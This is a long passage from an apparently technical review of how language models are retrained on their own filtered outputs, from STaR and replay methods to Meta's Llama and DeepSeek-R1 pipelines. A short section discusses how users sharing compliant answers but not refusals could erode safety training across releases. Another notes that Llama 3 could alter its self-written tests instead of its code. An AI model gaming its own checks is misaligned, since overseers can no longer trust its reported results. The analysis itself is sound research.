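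The hardest condition to meet in practice is that β holds in every round. The problems left after ten rounds are the ones that both the model and the labeler have repeatedly failed to solve, and a person who could answer a tenth of the original set might answer none of these. Amin and colleagues raise this difficulty and suggest that people could correct the improved model's nearly right attempts instead of starting from scratch. This is plausible for programming, but they did not test it.

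In those experiments, the labeler was the original Gemma 2 2B, which made up to 56,000 attempts per round at the failed GSM8K problems. The researchers used the known answers to decide which attempts to add to the filtered loop. Adding them raised test accuracy from 37.1% to 44.6%, or to 43.8% when half the added answers were wrong. Most of this gain did not depend on concentrating on failures, because accuracy still reached 42.0% when the labeler received randomly chosen problems, or 42.6% when half the added answers were also wrong. On MBPP, all the filtered versions scored between 31.6% and 33.4%, and none was clearly best.

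The labeler's attempts were in addition to the 56,000 that the current model made, so the gain on GSM8K may partly come from making more attempts. The experiments also trained each round on new data alone, starting from the previous weights, whereas the algorithm in the theorem accumulates data. They therefore support the practical claim that flawed supplementary data can help a self-training loop that filters its answers, but they don't test the theorem's algorithm.

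### Keeping solutions from earlier rounds

Pooling could help a filtered loop by preserving rare successes. If a model solves a problem in 2% of its attempts, 32 attempts produce no correct solution about half the time (0.98³² ≈ 0.52). Under replacement, the problem then drops out of that round's training set, even if the model solved it in the previous round. A pool would still contain the old solution, but it would also keep clumsy or accidentally correct solutions from weaker models.

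Qin, Liu and Liu (2025) come closest to testing this directly in *DIVE*. They trained Mistral-7B for up to six rounds of direct preference optimisation, pairing correct solutions with incorrect ones. In one version the pairs came from the latest model's solutions, and in another they came from the solutions of all rounds. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved in one attempt and in at least one of 50 attempts.

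| Problems and attempts per training problem | One attempt, latest only | One attempt, pooled | 50 attempts, latest only | 50 attempts, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 10 | 70.4 | 70.7 | 97.6 | 98.0 |
| GSM8K, 50 | 71.8 | 71.6 | 97.5 | 97.4 |
| MATH, 10 | 17.6 | 19.4 | 58.0 | 61.0 |
| MATH, 50 | 18.6 | 19.0 | 60.6 | 60.6 |

Pooling made a visible difference only on MATH with 10 attempts. Every MATH score in the study is a multiple of 0.2%, so Qin and colleagues probably tested on 500 problems. If so, the gain from 17.6% to 19.4% is only nine problems, which chance could easily explain. The two versions may also differ less than they appear to, because Qin and colleagues write that each round trains on all the preference pairs "constructed so far", which could mean that even the first version reused old pairs.

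Pooling's effect on variety was also uneven. With 50 attempts on GSM8K, it raised the score for distinct word sequences in correct solutions from 0.309 to 0.348, but with 10 attempts on MATH it lowered the score from 0.647 to 0.636. Choosing dissimilar solutions from the latest round raised the GSM8K score more, to 0.440. These results suggest that how solutions are chosen matters more for variety than the size of the pool.

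Other studies pool solutions without isolating the effect of pooling. Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *V-STaR*, trained Llama 2 and Code Llama models on human solutions plus the correct solutions from all earlier rounds, restarting from the base weights each time. They also trained a verifier, a second model that picks the best of many candidate answers. Three rounds with 16 attempts per problem beat a single round with 48. Similarly, Singh and colleagues reached 41.9% on MATH with three rounds and 40.3% with one round that used three times the usual number of solutions. Both results suggest that it is better to collect new solutions from an improved model than more solutions from an old one. A developer could do this and still keep the old solutions.

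Costello and colleagues first accumulated solutions across rounds. Performance improved, but they could not tell whether this came from the repeated rounds or the larger dataset. They switched to replacement, training each round on 2,000 newly generated GSM8K solutions, one per question, and continuing from the previous round's weights. Gemma 2 2B's score rose from 41.9% to 52.5% in the first round, then to 56.0%, 56.9% and 57.6%. Filtered replacement can therefore improve a model for several rounds without a growing dataset, though two thirds of the gain came in the first round.

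In unfiltered loops, keeping or discarding old data could determine whether the model held steady or got worse. No comparable effect has appeared in filtered loops, but the direct evidence comes from one model of modest size, and most of the differences were too small to interpret.

### Accuracy and variety

Self-training on filtered answers can make a model more accurate on a single attempt without expanding the set of problems it can solve. Researchers distinguish these effects with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and pass@k at high k shows whether the model can find a solution at all.

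In experiments by Amin and colleagues, five rounds of filtering raised pass@1 on the MBPP training problems from 22.7% to 62.6%, while pass@32 went from 69.8% to 69.0%. The model became far more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally, but it did not solve more problems within 32 attempts. *Progress or Regress?* (2024) reports a similar pattern across several datasets and training methods. With enough attempts, the first-round model could solve nearly all the problems on which later rounds seemed to improve.

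Early rounds of self-training sometimes increase the share of problems a model can solve in at least one of k attempts (pass@k). PaLM 2 improved at every value of k that Singh and colleagues tested, although the gain was usually largest at k = 1. In the GSM8K runs by Costello and colleagues, the first round raised Gemma's pass@20 from 76.0% to 83.0%. Later rounds barely changed pass@20, while pass@1 kept rising. Training on 6,000 human solutions gave a higher pass@20 than training on the same number of self-generated ones (85.6% compared with 81.0%), but a lower pass@1.

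The wording of solutions narrows more consistently. In Qin and colleagues' basic loop, variety fell over the rounds, and it fell further when the model made 50 attempts per problem instead of 10. The share of problems solved within 50 attempts stayed about the same. So the text can become less varied without the model solving fewer problems, at least over six rounds and on problems where one method is usually enough.

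Finite samples can cause this narrowing even though the selection formula gives all correct solutions equal weight and so leaves their proportions unchanged. Suppose one correct solution in twenty uses an unusual method, and the developer keeps ten correct solutions per problem. There is a 60% chance that none of the ten uses that method (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). Restarting from the original weights restores some of the model's knowledge of the method, but the model is then trained on a set without it before writing the next batch.

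Abilities that the check doesn't test can also decline. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) reports that simple self-improvement pipelines consistently raised the target score but weakened secondary abilities. By contrast, Singh and colleagues found no major decline across a broad set of 23 reasoning tasks after training on mathematics or code. They restarted training each round and ran only a few rounds, and both are reasons to expect less damage.

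### How developers run these loops now

The 2022 and 2023 scores are now out of date. STaR brought GPT-J to 10.7% on GSM8K, while Costello and colleagues raised a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from 78% to 91% in 2025. Most reasoning training now uses reinforcement learning, often with the GRPO algorithm, which compares each answer's score with the average for a group of answers to the same problem. Unlike STaR, GRPO also uses wrong answers, by making those that score below the average less likely.

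According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), current practice is overwhelmingly on-policy, and developers discard answers after a few training steps. They therefore replace data much more often than STaR does, and they continue training the current model instead of restarting from the original one. As in STaR, a fixed external check on the answers and a set of problems that is kept from batch to batch prevent filtered replacement from failing.

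Discarding answers wastes computation, because generating long solutions takes up much of the computing time. Researchers have therefore revived experience replay, an older technique that stores past attempts and mixes some of them into later training. *RLEP* (2025) describes a version with two training runs. The first fills a pool with verified solutions. At every update, the second mixes a few stored solutions to each problem with the model's new attempts.

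*ExGRPO* (2025) is one of the few papers to compare different shares of replayed data. Batches that were half replayed and half new gave the best results. A higher replay share limited exploration too much, and a 25% share made less use of past successes. Replay also stabilised the training of a Llama 3.1 8B base model by preserving its early lucky solutions. Both the replayed and the new data were self-generated, so the 50% result doesn't show how much outside data a loop needs.

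Keeping every old answer does not work well in this setting. Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, explain that the model changes quickly during training, so stored answers soon stop resembling what it would write and can destabilise training. They delete answers above a certain age and always include new ones in the batch. On five mathematics tests with three sizes of Qwen3, this did better than both plain GRPO and simple replay. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lowers the priority of stored attempts as they age, and *DyJR* (2026) uses a queue of recent successes to help the model keep producing alternative solutions. All three methods fall between replacing old data and accumulating all of it.

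Replay does not reliably restore lost variety. *Selective Expert Guidance for Effective and Diverse Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that after on-policy training, Qwen2.5-7B's pass@32 matched or fell below the untrained model's. In *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026), plain GRPO lowered a much smaller Qwen model's pass@8 on GSM8K from 77.6% to 75.5%, but raised its average over six tests from 44.2% to 45.4%. An existing method that mixes in stored solutions lowered that average to 43.0%. *ReFlow* (2026) also warns that replay reduces the number of new answers a developer must generate but does not guarantee better training.

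Developers still use rounds of fine-tuning on checked solutions between or after periods of reinforcement learning. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) describes a model for robots and other physical agents, trained with a recipe that DeepSeek used in 2025. After a first period of reinforcement learning, the model writes four candidate solutions per question. The developers filter these, partly with another language model that judges the reasoning, and use them to retrain a clean pretraining checkpoint. A second period of reinforcement learning starts from the retrained model. *OneReason Technical Report* (2026) argues that such a stage lets a recommendation model relearn from rare correct solutions that it tends to forget between GRPO updates.

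The choice between restarting and continuing also remains open. *AdaSTaR* (2025) lists STaR, V-STaR and ReST-EM among the methods that restart and several newer ones among those that continue. (It labels the second group "accumulating", but what accumulates there is training of the weights, and the data may still be new each round.)

*AuXSpec* (2026) describes a self-training loop that pools data across rounds to train a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to write formal specifications for programs. The model that wrote the third round's attempts had trained on data from the first two rounds and from a separate pipeline. Over the three rounds, the developers accepted 4,960 of 12,225 attempts, each of which could include several repairs. The accepted attempts yielded 6,652 training examples, including 384 recovered in a later search of the records. The last round supplied only 521 of these examples,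 partly because its attempts on problems reserved for reinforcement learning added none. Keeping only the last round's examples would have discarded more than nine tenths of the set.

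## A simulated deployment loop that pools checked traces

Researchers built the loops in the previous section to improve a model. In *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, Corrêa, Gelberg and colleagues (2025) ask whether repeated releases could also improve one by accident. In their scenario, people use a model and post the answers that worked, and the developer later trains the next release on web text that includes those posts. Few people post failed answers, so users filter the data without intending to. Two of the researchers, Ilia Shumailov and Yarin Gal, also worked on the 2024 *Nature* paper on model collapse, whose loop had no such filter.

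The researchers simulated the loop on planning puzzles, without users, and used a checking program to decide which answers to keep.

### How the loop works

In a planning task, the model is given a starting state, a goal and a set of permitted actions, and has to write a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Corrêa and colleagues generated 1,000 tasks in each of three domains. In Blocksworld, the model rearranges stacks of 2 to 10 blocks. In Rovers, it directs up to five Mars vehicles that take samples and photographs and transmit the results. In Sokoban, it pushes up to seven boxes to their goals in a walled grid, where a box in a corner may be permanently stuck. They ran a separate loop for each domain, starting from a version of Qwen3 4B that reasons in writing before it answers.

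In every round, the current model attempts all 1,000 tasks. VAL, a program commonly used in planning competitions, checks each plan, and the researchers discard every trace (the reasoning and the plan) that fails. They pool the valid traces with those from all earlier rounds and, for each task, keep only the trace with the shortest plan. If plans tie, they keep the one with the least reasoning. The next model trains on this set.

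The loop is a restricted form of accumulation. It keeps a task in the training set once any model has solved it, whereas STaR uses only the current model's traces. But the pooled set holds at most 1,000 traces, and a shorter plan replaces an older one. Keeping several traces per task made performance worse.

The paper's main text and appendix differ on which weights each round started from. According to the main text, each round continued from the previous model. According to the appendix, each round fine-tuned the original Qwen3 4B to avoid stacking adapters, which are small sets of added weights trained instead of the full model. The appendix is more specific and gives a reason, so each round probably restarted from the original model.

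### Gains over five rounds

The table gives the average number of tasks solved out of 1,000, over three runs of the whole loop.

| Domain | Original model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 52 | 110 | 132 | 149 | 142 | 154 |
| Rovers | 41 | 131 | 201 | 207 | 192 | 206 |
| Sokoban | 33 | 58 | 73 | 80 | 94 | 97 |
| Blocksworld, no curation | 52 | 71 | 82 | 84 | 84 | 79 |

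With curation, the number of solved tasks rose by 196% in Blocksworld, 401% in Rovers and 196% in Sokoban. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds. But the starting scores were low, and the fifth model still failed about 79% of the Rovers tasks and 90% of the Sokoban tasks.

The models also became more consistent. The original model solved about 52 Blocksworld tasks per run, but only 5 tasks in all three runs. After five rounds, the number solved in all three runs had risen to 38. It rose from 1 to 105 in Rovers and from 9 to 60 in Sokoban.

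These counts allow a rough check on whether the loop did more than make occasional successes reliable. Over three runs, the original model produced 156 correct Blocksworld plans. Since it solved 5 tasks every time, it solved at most 146 different ones. The fifth model solved 154 with one attempt at each. In Rovers, the fifth model solved 206 tasks and the original at most 121. In Sokoban, the fifth model solved 97 and the original at most 80. The fifth model therefore solved some tasks that the original had failed in all three runs. The original might have solved them with 50 attempts, but Corrêa and colleagues report no such test.

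Later models also found longer plans. In Blocksworld, most of the original model's plans had up to 20 steps, while the fifth model found many with up to 35. The researchers call this out-of-distribution generalisation and explain it as gradual progress, in which solutions to easy tasks teach a model enough to solve slightly harder ones. By the fifth round, though, the training set could already contain long plans found in earlier rounds, so plans longer than the original model's were not necessarily new relative to the fifth model's training data.

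A longer plan could also contain more unnecessary steps. Corrêa and colleagues note that any Blocksworld task with n blocks has a solution of at most 2n steps, or 20 for the largest tasks in the experiment. The 35-step plans may count picking up a block and putting it down as separate steps, which would double the limit to 40. When two generations solved the same task, their plans often had the same length, so an increase in unnecessary steps is unlikely to explain the trend.

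Reinforcement learning often makes a model's reasoning longer, but that did not happen here. Average reasoning length changed by about 2,000 tokens, rising in Rovers and falling slightly in the other two domains. The tie-breaking rule favours traces with less reasoning, which may have held the length down.

### Separating the filter from the pool

To find out how much curation mattered, Corrêa and colleagues also ran the Blocksworld loop without it. After five rounds, this version solved 79 tasks, compared with 154 for the curated one, even though its last training set held 4,017 traces and the curated set only 356. (A misprint in the paper assigns both numbers to the curated version. The larger one must belong to the uncurated version, because the preceding sentence describes curation as requiring less data.)

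At least nine in ten of the 4,017 traces must have contained a wrong plan, because the models that wrote them solved between 52 and 84 tasks a round, or about 373 in total. Training on the traces still raised the score from 52 to 79. The researchers think the model learned the planning notation and became better at following instructions.

The two versions differ in more than the validity check. The uncurated set had 4,017 traces for only 1,000 tasks, so it must have included several for many tasks, which the researchers had found made results worse. It was also eleven times as large as the curated set, and since both models made two passes over their data, the uncurated model took about eleven times as many training steps. The gap between 79 and 154 therefore combines the effects of checking plans, choosing one per task and training for different lengths of time.

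Corrêa and colleagues say curation is the key difference between their loop and the one in the *Nature* paper. But their uncurated version, which pooled traces from all rounds, never scored below the original model. When Amin and colleagues trained Gemma on unfiltered mathematics solutions and discarded the old ones each round, accuracy fell below where it started. Pooling might explain the difference, although the two experiments also used different models and tasks, and probably different starting weights.

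No version of the planning loop trained on the newest traces alone, so the study cannot isolate the effect of keeping earlier ones. The researchers say they pooled traces to prevent forgetting, reduce collapse and improve generalisation, but they did not test whether pooling did any of these things. Pooling did make the training set larger. The fifth Blocksworld model trained on 356 traces, each from a different task. The fourth model solved only about 142 tasks, so training on the newest traces alone would have covered about two fifths as many.

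Corrêa and colleagues also ran the loop for ten rounds and report no "imminent hints of model collapse", although improvement slowed after the fifth. They give no figures for the later rounds. If every round restarted from the original Qwen3, errors could build up only through the pool, where VAL had checked every plan, so ten rounds would be a mild test of collapse. A count of solved tasks would also not reveal a narrowing range of plans or damage to abilities other than planning.

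### Why fine-tuning on valid traces is reinforcement learning

REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, is a reinforcement-learning algorithm that raises each output's probability in proportion to its reward. Corrêa and colleagues prove that fine-tuning on valid traces is a special case of REINFORCE in which the reward is 1 for a valid trace and 0 for an invalid one.

Let π(y|x) be the probability that the model writes trace y when given task x, and let R be the reward. For N sampled traces, REINFORCE moves the weights in the direction

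(1/N) × the sum of R × ∇log π(y|x).

The term ∇log π(y|x) is the direction in which the trace's log-probability rises fastest. Invalid traces have R = 0 and drop out of the sum. If N₊ of the traces are valid, what remains is

(N₊/N) × the average of ∇log π(y|x) over the valid traces.

Supervised fine-tuning on the valid traces follows exactly this average, so both methods push the weights in the same direction. They differ only by the factor N₊/N, the success rate. For the original model on Blocksworld, that factor is 52/1,000, so REINFORCE would take a step about a twentieth as long at the same learning rate.

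Pooling adds traces from earlier models, which may have been more or less likely than the current model to write a given solution. Importance weighting corrects for this by multiplying each old trace's contribution by the ratio of the two probabilities. If a share m of the valid traces comes from an earlier model, fine-tuning on the mixture corresponds to REINFORCE with an effective reward, for each valid trace, proportional to

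(1 − m) + m × π_old(y|x)/π_new(y|x).

With m at one half, a valid trace that both models are equally likely to write gets a reward of 1. If the current model is only a quarter as likely to write it as the earlier one was, the reward rises to 2.5. If the current model is four times as likely, the reward falls to 0.625. Old traces therefore pull hardest towards valid solutions that the current model has become less likely to produce, which is a plausible reason for pooling to reduce forgetting. (Strictly, the second term also needs a constant factor, the new model's success rate divided by the old model's, which the proof omits.)

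The proof matches the experiment less closely. The first result applies to one step taken by the model that wrote the traces, while the fifth Blocksworld model took hundreds of steps on a fixed set. If each round restarted from the original Qwen3, most of the traces came from models other than the one in training. In the proof, R depends only on the trace itself, so the proof also does not cover the shortest-plan rule, which may exclude a valid trace because another model found a shorter plan.

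### Users' choices as an unstated reward

The proof matters for safety because users set the reward in the deployment scenario through the answers they share. A shared answer effectively gets a reward of 1, and any other answer gets 0. In deliberate reinforcement learning, developers choose the reward function and can build safety rules into it. Corrêa and colleagues worry that the unstated reward in deployment could push the weights in the opposite direction from safety training.

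If people post a model's answers that help with dangerous requests but never post its refusals, the refusals have a reward of zero and the next model trains only on examples of compliance. This would happen even though nobody chose to weaken the model's safety training. The researchers also warn that an accidental or malicious bias in the checking could build up over successive models.

Their experiment tests neither concern, because VAL applies an explicit rule that the researchers knew in advance, and they did not measure safety-related behaviour. The amount of outside data would also matter, since a steady supply can limit how far a favoured trait spreads (see the section on users' choices).

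### How closely the simulation resembles deployment

The self-generated share of the fine-tuning targets was probably 100%. Corrêa and colleagues write in their introduction that they mix valid traces "into the original data", but their formula for the training set and their description in the appendix include only valid traces. People supplied the tasks, the checking rule and much of the text Qwen3 was originally trained on, but no new solutions.

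In the scenario that motivates the study, by contrast, shared answers would be mixed with a large amount of other web text. The researchers say this has already happened, with GPT-3.5 training on web pages that included curated GPT-3 output. But they cite the 2020 GPT-3 paper, which cannot document the training data of a later model. Even if their account is right, they don't say how large the self-generated share was.

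Real feedback is also much harder to interpret than a verdict from VAL. *WildReward* (2026), which uses people's conversations with chatbots to train reward models, includes a rubric for judging an answer from the user's next message. A message such as "Okay, next question" counts as neutral because it shows neither approval nor disapproval. The grader may then assess the answer directly and raise or lower the score. Such a filter will make errors that an exact plan checker does not, and it may repeat them every round.

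The simulation also adds every valid trace to the pool and no invalid ones, whereas real users may overlook good answers and share persuasive wrong ones. Corrêa and colleagues compare their shortest-plan rule to programmers' preference for simple, elegant code. But the rule depends on successive models attempting exactly the same tasks, so that their solutions can be compared. Users of a real product would bring many new requests to each release.

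The researchers also deliberately used the same 1,000 tasks for training and testing, because they wanted to see whether a model could progress to harder tasks using only its own earlier solutions. The fifth Blocksworld model had not simply memorised the answers, since it solved 154 tasks although its pool contained valid solutions to 356. But without knowing how many of the 154 were among those 356, we cannot tell how much of the improvement would carry over to new tasks.

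Other evidence gives reason for caution about entirely new domains. In *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter model did well on the domains it had trained on but produced no valid plans for 500 tasks from two unfamiliar ones. Its plans were correctly written and rarely broke the rules, but they went in circles or wandered without approaching the goal. The study tested only one small model, and unfamiliar domains are a harder test than new tasks in a familiar domain. Corrêa and colleagues could have run the easier test by generating another 1,000 Blocksworld tasks and excluding them from the loop.

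## Post-training rounds at Meta and DeepSeek

Corrêa and colleagues simulated a company that keeps retraining on its own model's answers. Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek have done this with real products, and both have published technical reports on the data they used.

In these pipelines, the developer chose the prompts. The answers are self-generated data, but few if any are deployment traces, because no user was waiting for them and so nobody could record what a user did next. Meta had annotators write prompts and compare answers, and used no data from its own users for Llama 2. DeepSeek took some prompts from users who agreed to share their data, but used them to train a model that scores answers. The reports are therefore only indirect evidence about products like Cursor's coding models, which retrain on new usage data every few hours.

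### How Llama 2 got worse at rhyming

*Llama 2* (2023) describes five successive versions of Meta's chat model, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5, named after reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators wrote a prompt, saw responses from two variants of the model and chose the better answer. Meta used more than 1.4 million of these comparisons, plus public ones, to train reward models, which predict how much people would like an answer.

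Until V4, every round used only rejection sampling. The latest 70-billion-parameter model wrote several answers to each prompt, a reward model scored them, and Meta trained the next version on the highest-scoring answer. Meta doesn't report what share of the training data was self-generated, but the model wrote all the answers selected in this step. People supplied the prompts and the comparisons used to train the reward model. The smaller Llama 2 models also trained on the 70-billion-parameter model's answers, so in this step they learned from a stronger model's text.

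Through its third model version, V3, Meta discarded each round's answers after use, so it trained V3 only on answers from V2. The models kept improving overall, but V3 had more trouble than earlier versions composing rhyming lines in poems. In later rounds, Meta added top-scoring answers from all earlier versions, including V1 and V2. Meta reports that this change improved performance considerably and fixed the earlier problems.

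Meta did not measure either the loss or the recovery in a way that readers can check. It noticed the rhyming problem through "qualitative analysis", and it presents no figures for the remedy. What it did measure was how often the model's answers beat ChatGPT's. According to Meta's own reward models, Llama 2 won more than half of the comparisons on both helpfulness and safety after V3. With GPT-4 as the judge, the final version won more than 60%. (Human raters found the two models closer, with 36% wins and 31.5% ties for Llama 2.)

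An average like this can hide a lost skill. The helpfulness test had 584 prompts. If six of them had been requests for rhyming verse, losing all six would have lowered the win rate by about one percentage point.

Meta also made other changes around the time it introduced the remedy. It collected new comparisons and improved its reward models from round to round, and after V4 it added a stage of reinforcement learning with PPO, an algorithm that updates the model while it is writing answers. No comparison version had all these changes but trained only on the newest answers, so the old answers may not account for all of the improvement.

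Meta mentions, in a passage on sampling temperature, that every new version started from the base model. If so, the regression more likely came from the data than from repeated training overwriting the model's ability to rhyme. V3 learned to write poems as an assistant from V2's answers, and if those rhymed badly, it had no better ones to imitate. Pooling would bring back a better poem from V1, provided the reward model scored it highly enough. This explanation is an inference, since Meta left the cause to future research.

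Meta's remedy was narrower than the accumulation in the controlled experiments, because it kept the best old answers instead of all of them.

### What Llama 3's supervised data contained

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of post-training for Meta's models. In each round, Meta collected new human comparisons and example answers, using its latest models to generate the synthetic data. It then trained a reward model on the comparisons, fine-tuned the pretrained model on the example answers, and applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), the form of preference tuning described earlier.

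The supervised data had three main sources. The first was answers to the annotators' prompts. The best available chat model typically wrote 10 to 30 answers to each prompt, and the reward model chose one. The other two sources were synthetic data for particular skills and small amounts of human-curated data. The table breaks down the supervised data by subject. Meta published the figures in the first two columns, and the last is calculated from them.

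| Category | Share of examples | Average tokens per example | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| General English | 52.66% | 974 | 60.5% |
| Reasoning and tools | 21.19% | 662 | 16.5% |
| Code | 14.89% | 753 | 13.2% |
| Exam-like | 8.14% | 298 | 2.9% |
| Multilingual | 3.01% | 521 | 1.8% |
| Long context | 0.11% | 38,136 | 5.0% |

About one example in a thousand tests long context, but these examples contain a twentieth of the tokens. Token counts include the earlier turns of a conversation. The average example has 846 tokens, of which 310 are in the final response.

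These categories sort the data by subject, so none of the figures is a self-generated share. Meta writes that "most of our training data is model-generated", but it breaks down only the multilingual part by source: 44.2% came from existing language-processing datasets, 34.6% was translated reasoning data, 18.8% was rejection-sampled answers and 2.4% was human annotation. The translated data began as synthetic solutions to mathematical problems. If Llama models wrote all of those solutions, they supplied about 53% of the multilingual data, counting the rejection-sampled answers. But the multilingual part is only 3% of the whole set, and Meta treated it unusually, so the figure is weak evidence about the rest.

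### When Llama 3's own code did not help

Meta generated more than 2.7 million synthetic programming examples for supervised fine-tuning. The 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter models improved significantly when trained on data from a larger, more capable model, but in initial experiments, training the 405-billion-parameter model on its own output did not help and sometimes lowered its performance. Meta gives no scores for these experiments, but the result agrees with the laboratory finding that unfiltered self-training can lower accuracy.

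Meta checked the model's code by running it. The model wrote a programming problem inspired by a random snippet of existing code, then a solution and a set of tests. Software checked the solution for syntax errors and ran the tests. If anything failed, the software returned the error messages to the model, which tried again. Meta kept only the dialogues that eventually passed every check, about a million. The model got roughly 20% of the solutions wrong at first but corrected them.

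This check is weaker than the known answers in STaR or the plan checker in the planning loop, because the model wrote its own tests and, after a failure, could change the tests instead of the program. If it misunderstood the problem, it could write a wrong program and wrong tests that the program passed. Running the code adds outside information about whether the program works as the model expected, but less about whether it does what the problem asked.

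Stricter filtering caused a different problem. For ordinary programming answers, which often cannot be run, Meta had earlier versions of Llama 3 award one point for correctness and one for style, and kept only answers with both points. Scores on standard tests then fell, mainly because discarding answers had also removed a disproportionate number of difficult prompts from the training data. Meta corrected this by revising answers to the hardest prompts until they passed the filter.

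In the early rounds, Meta's data also contained too many emojis and exclamation points, and an overly apologetic tone. Meta deleted or rewrote some of these examples and limited the proportion containing phrases such as "I'm sorry". It does not explain where these habits came from. Selection by a reward model could have spread them, as users' choices spread a favoured trait, but they could also have come from the original prompts or human examples. In either case, Meta's developers checked the data between rounds and corrected the habits, a step the simulated selection loops did not include.

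### Why Llama 3 reused old comparisons in one stage and not another

Meta trained each round's reward model on all available comparisons but used only the latest batches for DPO, though elsewhere it says "primarily" the latest. The reward model therefore trained on accumulated data, while DPO came close to replacing earlier data with new data each round. In both stages, Meta left out pairs in which the annotators saw little difference between the answers.

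Meta's reason for using recent pairs is that they match more closely what the current model would write. The DPO formula shows why this matters. For a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, it calculates a margin

m = β × [ln(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − ln(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))],

where π gives an answer's probability under the model in training, π₀ gives its probability under the model at the start of the stage, and β is a constant that Meta set to 0.1. The pair's weight in the next update is proportional to 1/(1 + eᵐ). At the start, π and π₀ are the same, so m is zero and every pair has a weight of one half. This is true even of answers that the current model would almost never write.

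Suppose a pair from the first round contains a clumsy answer and a slightly better one. If the sixth-round model writes much better answers than either, learning to prefer the slightly better one helps it little. But the pair still gets as much initial weight as a pair of answers the sixth-round model might give.

A reward model judges answers rather than writing them, so it benefits from training on good and bad examples of many kinds. An annotator's comparison of two answers also stays useful when newer models appear, unless the standards for judging change. In *Llama 2*, Meta found that its reward models were still improving with more data, which is a reason to keep old comparisons. Meta also warned that a reward model can quickly lose accuracy if its training data lacks the latest model's style of output, so it gathered new comparisons before each round of tuning.

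Cost may be another reason to keep earlier human comparisons, though Meta does not give it. The comparisons come from outside the model and are expensive to collect, so they are harder to replace than answers, which the model can generate cheaply.

Meta gives no equally clear rule for its supervised examples. Stronger models supplied larger datasets as the rounds progressed, and the final mix repeated some high-quality sources several times and reduced others. Whether the six rounds count as accumulation or replacement therefore depends on the part of the pipeline.

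### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 and described the method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The September 2025 version in *Nature*, by Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, adds scores for the intermediate models. The pipeline has six steps:

1. Train the base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The result, R1-Zero, reasoned well but was hard to read and mixed languages.
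2. Collect correct solutions from R1-Zero, have another DeepSeek model and human annotators make them more readable, and fine-tune DeepSeek-V3-Base on a few thousand of them. This gives Dev1.
3. Train Dev1 by reinforcement learning to produce Dev2.
4. Have Dev2 write several solutions to each of a large set of reasoning problems, and keep about 600,000 correct ones. Add about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions, translation and other tasks.
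5. Return to DeepSeek-V3-Base and fine-tune it on all 800,000 examples, which gives Dev3.
6. Train Dev3 by reinforcement learning on reasoning and general requests to produce R1.

In step 4, DeepSeek checked many of the solutions with fixed rules. Where this was impossible, DeepSeek-V3 compared the solution with a reference answer. DeepSeek also removed solutions that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or code blocks, because these were hard to read. The filter therefore selected for style as well as correctness.

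DeepSeek published exact counts for the combined set. The last three columns are calculated from them.

| Domain | Examples | Average tokens | Total tokens | Share of examples | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 6,094 | 2.41 billion | 49.1% | 55.9% |
| Code | 211,129 | 7,436 | 1.57 billion | 26.2% | 36.4% |
| Science | 10,124 | 4,929 | 0.05 billion | 1.3% | 1.2% |
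| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 | 0.03 billion | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 | 0.25 billion | 22.1% | 5.9% |
| All | 804,745 | 5,355 | 4.31 billion | 100% | 100% |

The four reasoning domains contain 626,933 examples, more than the 600,000 in DeepSeek's description. The difference may come from software-engineering examples, which the text groups with the additional 200,000 but the table probably counts as code.

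By DeepSeek's rounded figures, Dev2 wrote the solutions in about 75% of the examples, so these were self-generated. The self-generated share of tokens was higher because reasoning solutions are long. It was 94% if Dev2 wrote everything in the four reasoning domains, or about 89% if about 27,000 of the code examples came from elsewhere and were of average length.

These figures are probably lower limits on the text that DeepSeek's own models wrote. The other 200,000 examples included parts of DeepSeek-V3's supervised dataset, and for some tasks DeepSeek-V3 wrote reasoning to go before the answer, so we can't assume this part was human-written without more information. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the developers had also already trained DeepSeek-V3 partly on reasoning from an earlier R1-series model.

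The same data are tiny compared with the pretraining corpus. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an independent study of the model, reports a corpus of 14.8 trillion tokens for DeepSeek-V3. The whole fine-tuning set is 0.03% of that, and three passes over it amount to less than 0.1%.

DeepSeek noticed that its pretraining corpus also contained model-generated text, since some of the web pages included many answers from OpenAI's models. It says it did not deliberately add synthetic data from OpenAI in the last phase of pretraining.

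DeepSeek also used the 800,000 examples to fine-tune six smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families. For those models, the self-generated share was zero.

### What happened after R1's restart

Guo and colleagues report scores for the model from each stage, including those immediately before and after the restart. The table shows a selection of these scores, in per cent.

| Test | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
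|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| IF-Eval (following format instructions) | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (preferred answers) | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 91.1 | 88.7 | 92.2 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 28.2 | 24.9 | 30.1 |
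| C-Eval (Chinese examinations) | 91.9 | 86.4 | 91.8 |

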